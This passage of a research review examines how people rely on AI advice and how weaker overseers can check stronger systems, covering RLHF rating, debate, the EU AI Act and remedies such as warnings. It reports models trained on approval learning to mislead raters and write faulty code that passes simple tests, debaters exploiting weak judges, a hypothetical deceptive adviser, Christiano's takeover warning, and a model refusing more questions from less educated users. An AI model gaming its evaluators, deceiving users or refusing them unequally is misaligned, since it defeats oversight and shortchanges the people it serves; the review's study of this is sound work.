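Trust in AI was the strongest predictor in Shaw and Nave's experiments but made no detectable difference in Aldahoul and colleagues'. Other research mostly supports Shaw and Nave's finding. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which conversations with AI were less persuasive to people who distrusted it.

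The timing of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so a participant who had just adopted the chatbot's answers five times, without knowing that some were wrong, might have rated it as trustworthy for that reason. Aldahoul and colleagues asked beforehand, which rules this out. The tasks also differ. Someone stuck on a puzzle has to decide whether to believe the chatbot, while people discussing taxes can consider its arguments whether or not they trust it.

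An experiment that changes people's opinion of the chatbot gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who read a strong warning that the model was biased rated it as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10. But a warning about bias casts doubt on the model's honesty, not its intelligence.

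Trust can also rise without any check on accuracy. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people's ratings of the chatbot improved steadily during weeks of ordinary use, before the hidden persuasion began.

Research from 2022, cited in Colombatto and colleagues' study of event planning, suggests that self-confidence may affect people's reliance on AI more than their confidence in the system does. If so, the effect of ability depends on how accurately people judge their own. Someone who scores 40% alone and knows it will rely heavily on the chatbot and usually benefit, but someone with the same score who thinks he scores 80% may reject advice that would have helped him. A study that measures only ability would average these two kinds of people together.

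### Knowing how AI works

AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what AI systems are and how they work, is a kind of domain knowledge. Surprisingly, people with less of it tend to be more receptive to AI, according to "Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity", a 2025 paper by Tully, Longoni and Appel that Shaw and Nave cite. Tully and colleagues attribute this to awe. People who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical, and therefore more willing to use it, but they do not rate its abilities more highly than other people do.

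That last point makes it hard to describe the effect as deference to apparent intelligence. Being willing to use a chatbot is also different from believing its mistakes. Someone unimpressed by AI may rarely use it but still accept whatever it tells them.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment that addresses influence more directly. People spent about 15 minutes role-playing a language model in training. The exercise improved their AI literacy and made AI less persuasive to them, but neither their own ratings of their literacy nor their trust in AI accounted for the drop in persuasion. The exercise may have taught them something they could not report, or just made them more watchful for a while. Either way, asking people how much they know about AI may be a poor way to find out who is vulnerable to its influence.

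### Professionals and wrong advice

Doctors are well educated and presumably score above average on intelligence tests, so studying them helps test whether low ability explains overreliance on AI. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time and very experienced ones about 82%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the inexperienced radiologists and 46% for the very experienced ones.

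Experience therefore made a large difference when the advice was bad but almost none when it was good, as one would expect if the experienced radiologists were better at spotting errors. When the system was wrong, the least experienced radiologists did about as well as Daniel does in the invented example. But even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time in these cases. The groups were also small.

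In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The training therefore did not make them immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

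Professionals may also lose some of the skill they need to catch errors. Shaw and Nave cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which found that doctors got worse at performing colonoscopies without AI after they had started using it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI assistance was the cause, a doctor who now spots 60% of a system's errors might spot fewer after a year of using it.

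These studies compare professionals with different amounts of experience, or professionals given advice with and without planted errors. They don't compare more and less intelligent professionals, but they do show that high general ability is not enough to protect people from wrong advice, even in their own field.

### Worse answers for less educated users

The chatbot in the example gives Ruth and Daniel equally good advice, but a real one might not. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara (2024) gave three AI models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, preceded by a short invented biography of the user. The models answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little formal education or weak English. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, also declined to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users from abroad, compared with under 4%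 when it had no biography.

These models are now old, and newer ones may treat users differently in this way less often or not at all. Few people give a chatbot a biography of themselves, but many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, and a user's spelling and vocabulary also give some indication of education.

If chatbots still give less able users less accurate answers, those users are at a disadvantage however much they defer. Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time for Ruth but only 90% for Daniel, who spots 20% of its errors as before. Ruth still scores 98%, but Daniel drops from 96% to 92%, which is still far above the 40% he would score alone. The gap between them grows from 2 points to 6, even though neither has changed how they treat the chatbot's advice.

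## What happens when the person overseeing an AI system knows less than it does?

Although Ruth could check the adviser's arithmetic and Daniel could not, she may be no better placed than he is to check an AI system's work when it designs a drug or rewrites a bank's software. Overseeing an AI system means checking what it produces, with the power to correct or stop it, and organisations usually give this job to capable people. But an overseer's ability to judge an answer depends on how far ahead of her the system is, and being cleverer than other people may not help. If a system far outperforms both Ruth and Daniel, they fall in the bottom row of the earlier table of predictions. Like Goldman's novice, neither can judge the message, and both have equal reason to go by how expert its source seems.

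Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that in November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared a person overseeing a more knowledgeable AI system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The comparison isn't exact, since an overseer may be able to switch the system off. But overseers gain little from being able to reject answers if they can't tell which ones to reject.

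Adults can be in this position on ordinary questions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, when people had low confidence, AI advisers persuaded them equally well of true and false answers. False answers were less persuasive than true ones only among people who were already confident of the truth, and few were. Participants gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

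People can oversee an AI system by rating its answers during training, approving its decisions one at a time, or reviewing its finished work.

### Rating answers in training

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. A rater sometimes has only a minute to read a question and judge one or more answers. Nobody tells her which answers are right, so the training rewards whatever she approves of.

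Suppose a model is right a proportion c of the time, and raters approve a proportion p of its right answers and q of its wrong ones. Then:

approval = c × p + (1 − c) × q

In this invented example, raters approve 90% of right answers.

| Model | Answers that are right | Wrong answers that raters approve | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| After becoming more accurate | 60% | 30% | 66% |
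| After becoming more convincing when wrong | 50% | 60% | 75% |

Training that maximises approval would favour the last model over the more accurate one. The reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one is p − q, so it shrinks as wrong answers become more convincing. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, p equals q and greater accuracy brings no extra reward. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) also warn, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, that such training would produce models that merely sound truthful.

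*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration with human raters. It tested small language models before and after this kind of training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

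| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on ratings of general chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so the evaluators had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from rewarding an imperfect sign of correctness, not from reinforcement learning in general.

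During training, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, instead of having people rate the programs. They chose this substitute because they had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests. Its results agreed with the evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The models are small and now old, and longer time limits might have helped the evaluators. Wen and colleagues also did not compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment can't show whether more capable evaluators would have been harder to mislead.

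Later experiments have used AI models as the judges. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained models to argue against each other before a weaker AI judge (described in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). The models became more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, models trained through such arguments exploited the scoring less than models trained in the ordinary way on AI ratings. The problem Wen and colleagues described therefore persists with AI judges, but its size depends on how the judging works.

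Paul Christiano, who pioneered training on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks the problem could end in disaster. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions that matter on Earth and people can no longer stop them (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). According to Field, he and Hinton regard training on human feedback as a temporary fix, because it teaches a system to get high scores rather than to help people. In an interview introduced by Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

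Wen and colleagues' results support Christiano's premise that rewarding approval can reward the wrong thing. His conclusion also requires systems that pursue goals people don't share and are capable enough to prevail, which an experiment on misleading answers can't establish.

### Approving single decisions

Once a system is in use, an overseer may have to approve its decisions one by one. For example, Ruth might work at a bank where an AI system recommends refusing certain loans. She sees the application, the recommendation and perhaps a reason for it, and she has forty more applications to review before lunch.

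Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a review which found that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is worse when people have a lot on their minds but also occurs when they have only one task. They suspect overseers are at particular risk, because someone whose job is to evaluate an advanced system may assume it is very good. The radiologists and doctors who followed wrong AI advice in the trials described earlier were overseers of this kind, and they had years of training in the subject.

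Adding a person can even make decisions worse. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People and AI together typically did worse than the AI system alone when the system was better at the task, though they typically did better than either alone when people were better at it.

False alarms help explain this. Suppose each decision has two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right result, and Ruth spots 60% of the system's errors. If the system is right 80% of the time, she improves the results as long as she overrides fewer than 15% of its correct recommendations. That limit falls to about 3% if the system is right 95% of the time, and to about 0.6% if it is right 99% of the time. An overseer who used to improve the results can therefore start to make them worse when the developer improves the system, even if she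 is as good at her job as before.

This calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a wrong approval could bankrupt the bank and a wrong refusal would only lose it a customer, many false alarms may be worth accepting to catch one wrong approval. Average accuracy also doesn't measure a person's ability to take responsibility for a decision and explain it to the applicant.

### What European law requires

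The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. Under Article 14, providers must design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Under another article, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

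These requirements are not yet binding. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing as one reason delays in the technical standards companies need to comply. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the part of the Act containing Article 14 will now apply to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, it will apply from August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for those products.

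The same amendment weakened a duty that affects how well-informed overseers are. Companies previously had to ensure that staff working with AI systems understood them sufficiently, but now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. According to the amendment, the stricter duty did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones.

Critics doubt that a right to intervene achieves much. Writing about government algorithms in 2022, Ben Green argued that people mostly cannot do what oversight rules expect of them, so the rules can make faulty systems look acceptable. He wanted agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier objected in 2025 that the AI Act puts the duty concerning automation bias mainly on the system's provider, although the bias also depends on the overseer's working conditions.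 They also questioned whether the law should require awareness of the bias rather than regulate the bias itself. The trial in Pakistan, where the chatbot's errors misled even trained doctors, gives this last objection some support.

Despite these criticisms, Article 14 can help when an overseer has information that the system lacks. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant's employer has just closed can overrule the system without understanding how it works. The law helps less when the overseer's only evidence is the system's own output.

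### Reviewing finished work

A reviewer has more time than someone approving loans, and can ask questions or look things up. Recchia and colleagues tested how much these advantages help. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model as much as they liked. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and had chosen the questions so that its initial answer was right on three of the four.

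Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but would have got 75% by accepting its initial answers. Offering half of them a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference. Participants who scored higher on numeracy or syllogisms were slightly more accurate (correlations of 0.25 and 0.15), but scores on a cognitive reflection test were not detectably related to accuracy. In a fuller analysis, neither numeracy nor cognitive reflection predicted how far people moved towards the model's answer. This fits the idea that differences in ability matter less when the questions are too hard for everyone, though four questions per person is a crude test.

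In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model happened to argue for the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Catching contradictions takes skill, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it would fail against a model whose mistakes were consistent.

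Their second study gave reviewers far better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 similar questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question. Half also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so some 16 hours of research per person produced no better results than accepting every answer. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

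An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people and a model together outperformed either alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly after longer conversations with the model. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That is sensible, but it improves on the model's own answers only while people know things that the model doesn't.

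### Debate before a non-expert judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for a weaker judge to oversee stronger systems. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and the judge picks a winner. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a false argument when the other side points it out, but the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

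Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued over a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. Other judges instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges reached the right answer more often with debates, which were also about a third shorter than the sessions with an adviser. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

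*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found an advantage with AI debaters on similar stories.

| Experiment | Judges without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |

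Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive and tested them on AI judges. The judges found the truth more often when the debaters were more persuasive. But judges with a single adviser, like a person who asks one chatbot for advice, found it less often when that adviser was more persuasive.

In both experiments, the judges' main disadvantage was that they had not read the story, but they could follow the arguments and trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger systems may also reason better than their judges, and that without genuine quotations a debater could invent a different story. Two studies from 2022 had found that short debates did not help people answer this kind of question when they saw only limited evidence. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which AI judges with the same information as the debaters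 did not consistently benefit from a debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) later tested debate on real-world claims about COVID-19. People again judged claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. When a single adviser disagreed with a judge's initial belief, average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people who had started with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, so the adviser talked many of them out of a correct belief.

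Carro and colleagues ran the newest test, with 507 people in total and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). After a session with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

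These percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. The debate group also started further behind, which gave it more room to improve, and the final gap of 9 points between the two groups could be due to chance too. The best results came from combining several judges' votes and weighting them by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Replacing people with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. When no beliefs were planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

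Even in a debate, judges respond to how a speaker sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in a style meant to sway readers, for example by making them longer or more technical. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The estimate for technical language alone was 7.2 points, but so few people judged each style that this could be chance.

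The true effect on ordinary debates may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but speaking order may not explain the difference. There were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier to solve.

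### Checking the result instead

In all these experiments, people judge arguments, but overseers may not need to, because many results are easier to check than to produce. A computer may take months to factor a very large number, but anyone with a calculator program can check the answer by multiplying the factors. A manager who could not write a payroll program can still check whether it paid the staff correctly. On this view, an overseer needs good tests and records much more than she needs to match the system's intelligence.

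Khan and colleagues note that using weaker models to supervise stronger ones generally relies on the assumption that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. In his argument about the flawed evaluator, Dunning assumes instead that the two often take the same knowledge. Each assumption holds for some tasks. Dunning himself accepts that anyone can see whether a free throw went in, and Goldman's layperson can see whether an eclipse arrives when predicted. The question is how much of what AI systems do can be checked this easily.

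People can test a program without understanding it, but the tests cover only the situations they choose. Wen and colleagues' evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, and after training, the model produced faulty programs that passed them all. If a program gives the wrong result for 1% of inputs, five tests with random inputs would miss the fault 95% of the time, and it takes about 300 to reduce that to 5%. A computer can easily run 300 tests, but someone has to know the right results.

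The same arithmetic applies to track records. If a system has made 300 decisions without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 1%. This is strong evidence, and an overseer can collect it without expertise, provided that she can find out whether each decision was right and that the next decisions resemble the earlier ones.

A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that an AI's good record can itself be dangerous. In its example, a politician's AI adviser has been right many times, including once when she ignored it, with serious consequences. When it falsely tells her that a trusted colleague is undermining her, she has no particular reason to check this claim more carefully than the true ones. The example assumes a system that intends to deceive, and it isn't evidence that one exists. But honest mistakes raise the same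 problem, because a record built on routine questions gives little information about how the system will do on a rare and different one, and people's trust carries over anyway.

Training on answers that can be checked automatically has helped AI systems make rapid progress in mathematics. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues mention OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but they add that evaluating a scientific explanation or a new hypothesis often takes more than checking a final answer. Even automatic checking can fail if the checker is incomplete and accepts work that doesn't do what people wanted.

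Overseers can therefore be less capable than the systems they oversee, but the size of the gap matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) on four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. In each game, a weaker AI system oversaw a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, overseers succeeded most often in the debate, but in all four games they succeeded less often when the system they oversaw was stronger.

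An AI system's answers are also harder to check when the results take longer to arrive. If a system tells Daniel what his fund is worth, he can compare the figure with his next statement. But when it advises him on how to invest his pension, he may wait thirty years for the result, and even then he won't know whether a good return came from the advice or from a rising market.

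## What helps people reject wrong AI advice and keep right advice?

When nobody can check an AI system's answers in time, users have to decide for themselves which ones to accept. A useful remedy has to help them reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones too. Telling them to ignore the system altogether would stop them from following wrong answers, but they would also lose the right ones.

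Suppose a system answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. A user who rejects its answer picks the other option. The figures below are invented.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 70% | 78% |
| Warning that lowers trust in everything | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Remedy that helps users spot errors | 90% | 50% | 82% |

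The warning and the better remedy both reduce how often users follow wrong answers by 20 points, so an experiment that used only wrong answers would rate them equally. But with the warning, the user loses 16 right decisions by rejecting right answers and gains only 4 by rejecting wrong ones. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one here, a remedy improves decisions overall only if it reduces how often users follow wrong answers by more than four times as many points as it reduces how often they follow right ones. This requirement gets stricter as the system becomes more accurate, as it does with an overseer's false alarms.

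### Payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were more selective about a chatbot's advice when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback. The 450 participants solved puzzles with a chatbot that was secretly wrong about half the time. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers and followed 92.2% of its right ones, compared with 20.0% and 87.6% in the group without payment or feedback. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

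Much of the improvement may have come from people trying harder at the puzzles. On the one puzzle each participant did without the chatbot, payment and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points, from 42.4% to 64.2%. On the other puzzles, accuracy rose by about 12 points when the chatbot was right and 15 when it was wrong. The gap in accuracy between puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong shrank only from 38 points to 36, so people still depended on the quality of its answers nearly as much as before.

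Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that feedback matters by itself, because unpaid participants followed a bad adviser less once they learned the right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback in three of their experiments on film details, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

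| Experiment | With AI, unpaid | With AI, paid | Without AI, unpaid | Without AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 10% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Fourth | 11% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| Fifth | 7% | 14% | 27% | 27% |

Paid participants asked for advice on fewer of the six questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in the third experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth). Asking less often can't explain the result of the fifth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically and accuracy still doubled, so some people must have seen the AI's answer and rejected it. They may have looked up the answer elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether they did. Even with payment, people with AI were only about half as accurate as people without it.

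The AI in these experiments was almost always wrong, so people would have improved just as much by ignoring all its advice. The results therefore can't show whether they judged the advice better or just became less willing to follow any of it.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Payment gives people a reason to think, and designers can also make thinking harder to avoid. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing, in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI system identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

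In one design, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. In the ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
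|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but made almost no difference overall. The averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 5-point loss on the rest nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on those. If both effects stayed the same with a system that was right 95% of the time, forcing would make people's decisions less accurate overall.

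The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so there is no evidence that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. Answering first does give people their own answer to defend, which Marcoccia and colleagues' participants lacked. This may help them reject wrong advice, but people who commit to an answer first often give good advice too little weight. Users may also resist forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

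In a later study, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. Full explanations may have made the suggestions easier to check. For example, adding up the distances along a suggested path takes less work than finding the shortest one.

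### Warnings

Warnings cost less than payment and take less of the user's time than forcing. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested warnings in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct them to persuade. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would take.

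The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%. This was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 3 in the second, because the chatbots had not changed people's views much. A general warning that the chatbot might have an agenda seems to have been enough, since it reduced the change by 3.2 points and also telling people which side the chatbot would take reduced it by 3.5, which was not a detectable difference.

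Trust in AI in general fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance. That is encouraging, because the warning in the invented table fails by lowering trust in everything. But people can still discount whatever this particular chatbot tells them, including what is true. Rand and other researchers had earlier used a chatbot to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and the same warning might make such conversations less effective too. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, and their political questions had no right answers to judge people's final views against.

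The task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) did have right answers. In the first experiment, 175 students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI system labelled each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all with the same 40:60 mix of dark and light cells. Students misclassified 29% of those 10 samples if they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% if they had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 13% if they had read that 20% were wrong.

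Those two messages contain the same information. Vicente and Matute conclude that mentioning the errors works better, but in their direct comparison, the difference between 13% and 20% could easily be chance. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the task with AI.

The groups did equally well on samples that the AI labelled correctly, so the warnings did no visible harm. But the students could classify nearly all of those samples without help, so ignoring the AI would barely have lowered their scores. Vicente and Matute describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which either message made people less likely to accept an AI system's recommendations in general. That looks more like the effect of the warning in the invented table.

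A user who knows an AI's error rate still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. The students who had received no information made the most errors on the samples the AI got wrong, even though their later estimate of its error rate was the most accurate of the three groups (22%, against a true rate of 17%). In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who used the AI after reading a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

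### Stating uncertainty or giving no answer

A system could instead mark the answers most likely to be wrong. The evidence on this is mixed. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that a system's first-person statements of uncertainty can reduce overreliance when people look up facts. But one of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs, which displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, worked no better than an explanation alone.

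Alternatively, the system can withhold doubtful answers, which researchers call abstention. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do get. Each of 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and gave an initial answer to each before seeing any advice on it. For one group, the AI advised every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions the AI displayed "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

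| Participants | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when it sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses to abstention was statistically significant, but the fall among everyone else could be due to chance. When the AI always gave advice, people who thought themselves skilled accepted less of it as the experiment went on, and abstention seems to have prevented that decline. These people also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues think the lower effort explains the result, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

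The AI's advice was always right, and the researchers chose at random when it would abstain. The experiment therefore shows that abstention can make some people more willing to accept good advice, but it didn't test whether abstention helps people reject bad advice. A system in real use would try to abstain when it was likely to be wrong, so that fewer errors reached the user. How well that works depends on how well the system can identify its own errors, because a system that does this poorly will also withhold right answers.

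A system can also give information without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical help or the police in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. Recommendations from a biased system led both groups to call the police more often when the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. But these participants had no bias for AI to correct, so the result doesn't show whether flags would also weaken the influence of good advice.

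### Do less able users benefit as much?

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these remedies helps people with lower intelligence scores as much as others. Shaw and Nave measured fluid intelligence, so they could have made this comparison for payment and feedback, but their main paper doesn't report it. Marcoccia and colleagues, Orchinik and Rand, and Vicente and Matute don't break down their results by ability either.

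Most of the evidence concerns need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into halves by need for cognition and looked at cases where the AI was wrong. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the ordinary designs first, then for forcing. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

| When the AI was wrong | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
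|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 9% → 26% | 8% → 29% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 3% → 6%* | 2% → 11% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 50% → 37%* | 77% → 57% |

They conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy thinking. The figures support this less clearly than their abstract suggests. The top row is nearly the same for both groups, and a change that is significant in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. With the ordinary designs, people low in need for cognition followed fewer of the AI's wrong choices than people high in it, because they made more mistakes of their own.

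Later studies are consistent with Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion. In De Jong and colleagues' experiments, people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a project on fitting the type of AI support to the user, cites evidence that people high in need for cognition also gain more from an explanation without a recommendation. But need for cognition is only weakly related to intelligence, so less intelligent people might respond differently.

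Wolczynski and colleagues came closer to testing ability by checking whether the effect of abstention depended on how accurate people's own first answers were. They found no sign that it did. It depended instead on how skilled people thought they were. However, accuracy on a few financial questions is a rough measure of domain knowledge, and all the advice was right.

The remedies also differ in how much they demand of the user. Payment and forcing encourage people to think, which helps only if they can find the error by thinking. Daniel could spend ten minutes on an answer about compound interest and still miss the error. Feedback would at least teach him how often the chatbot is wrong. But if he still couldn't tell which answers were wrong, he might follow all of them less often, including the right ones.

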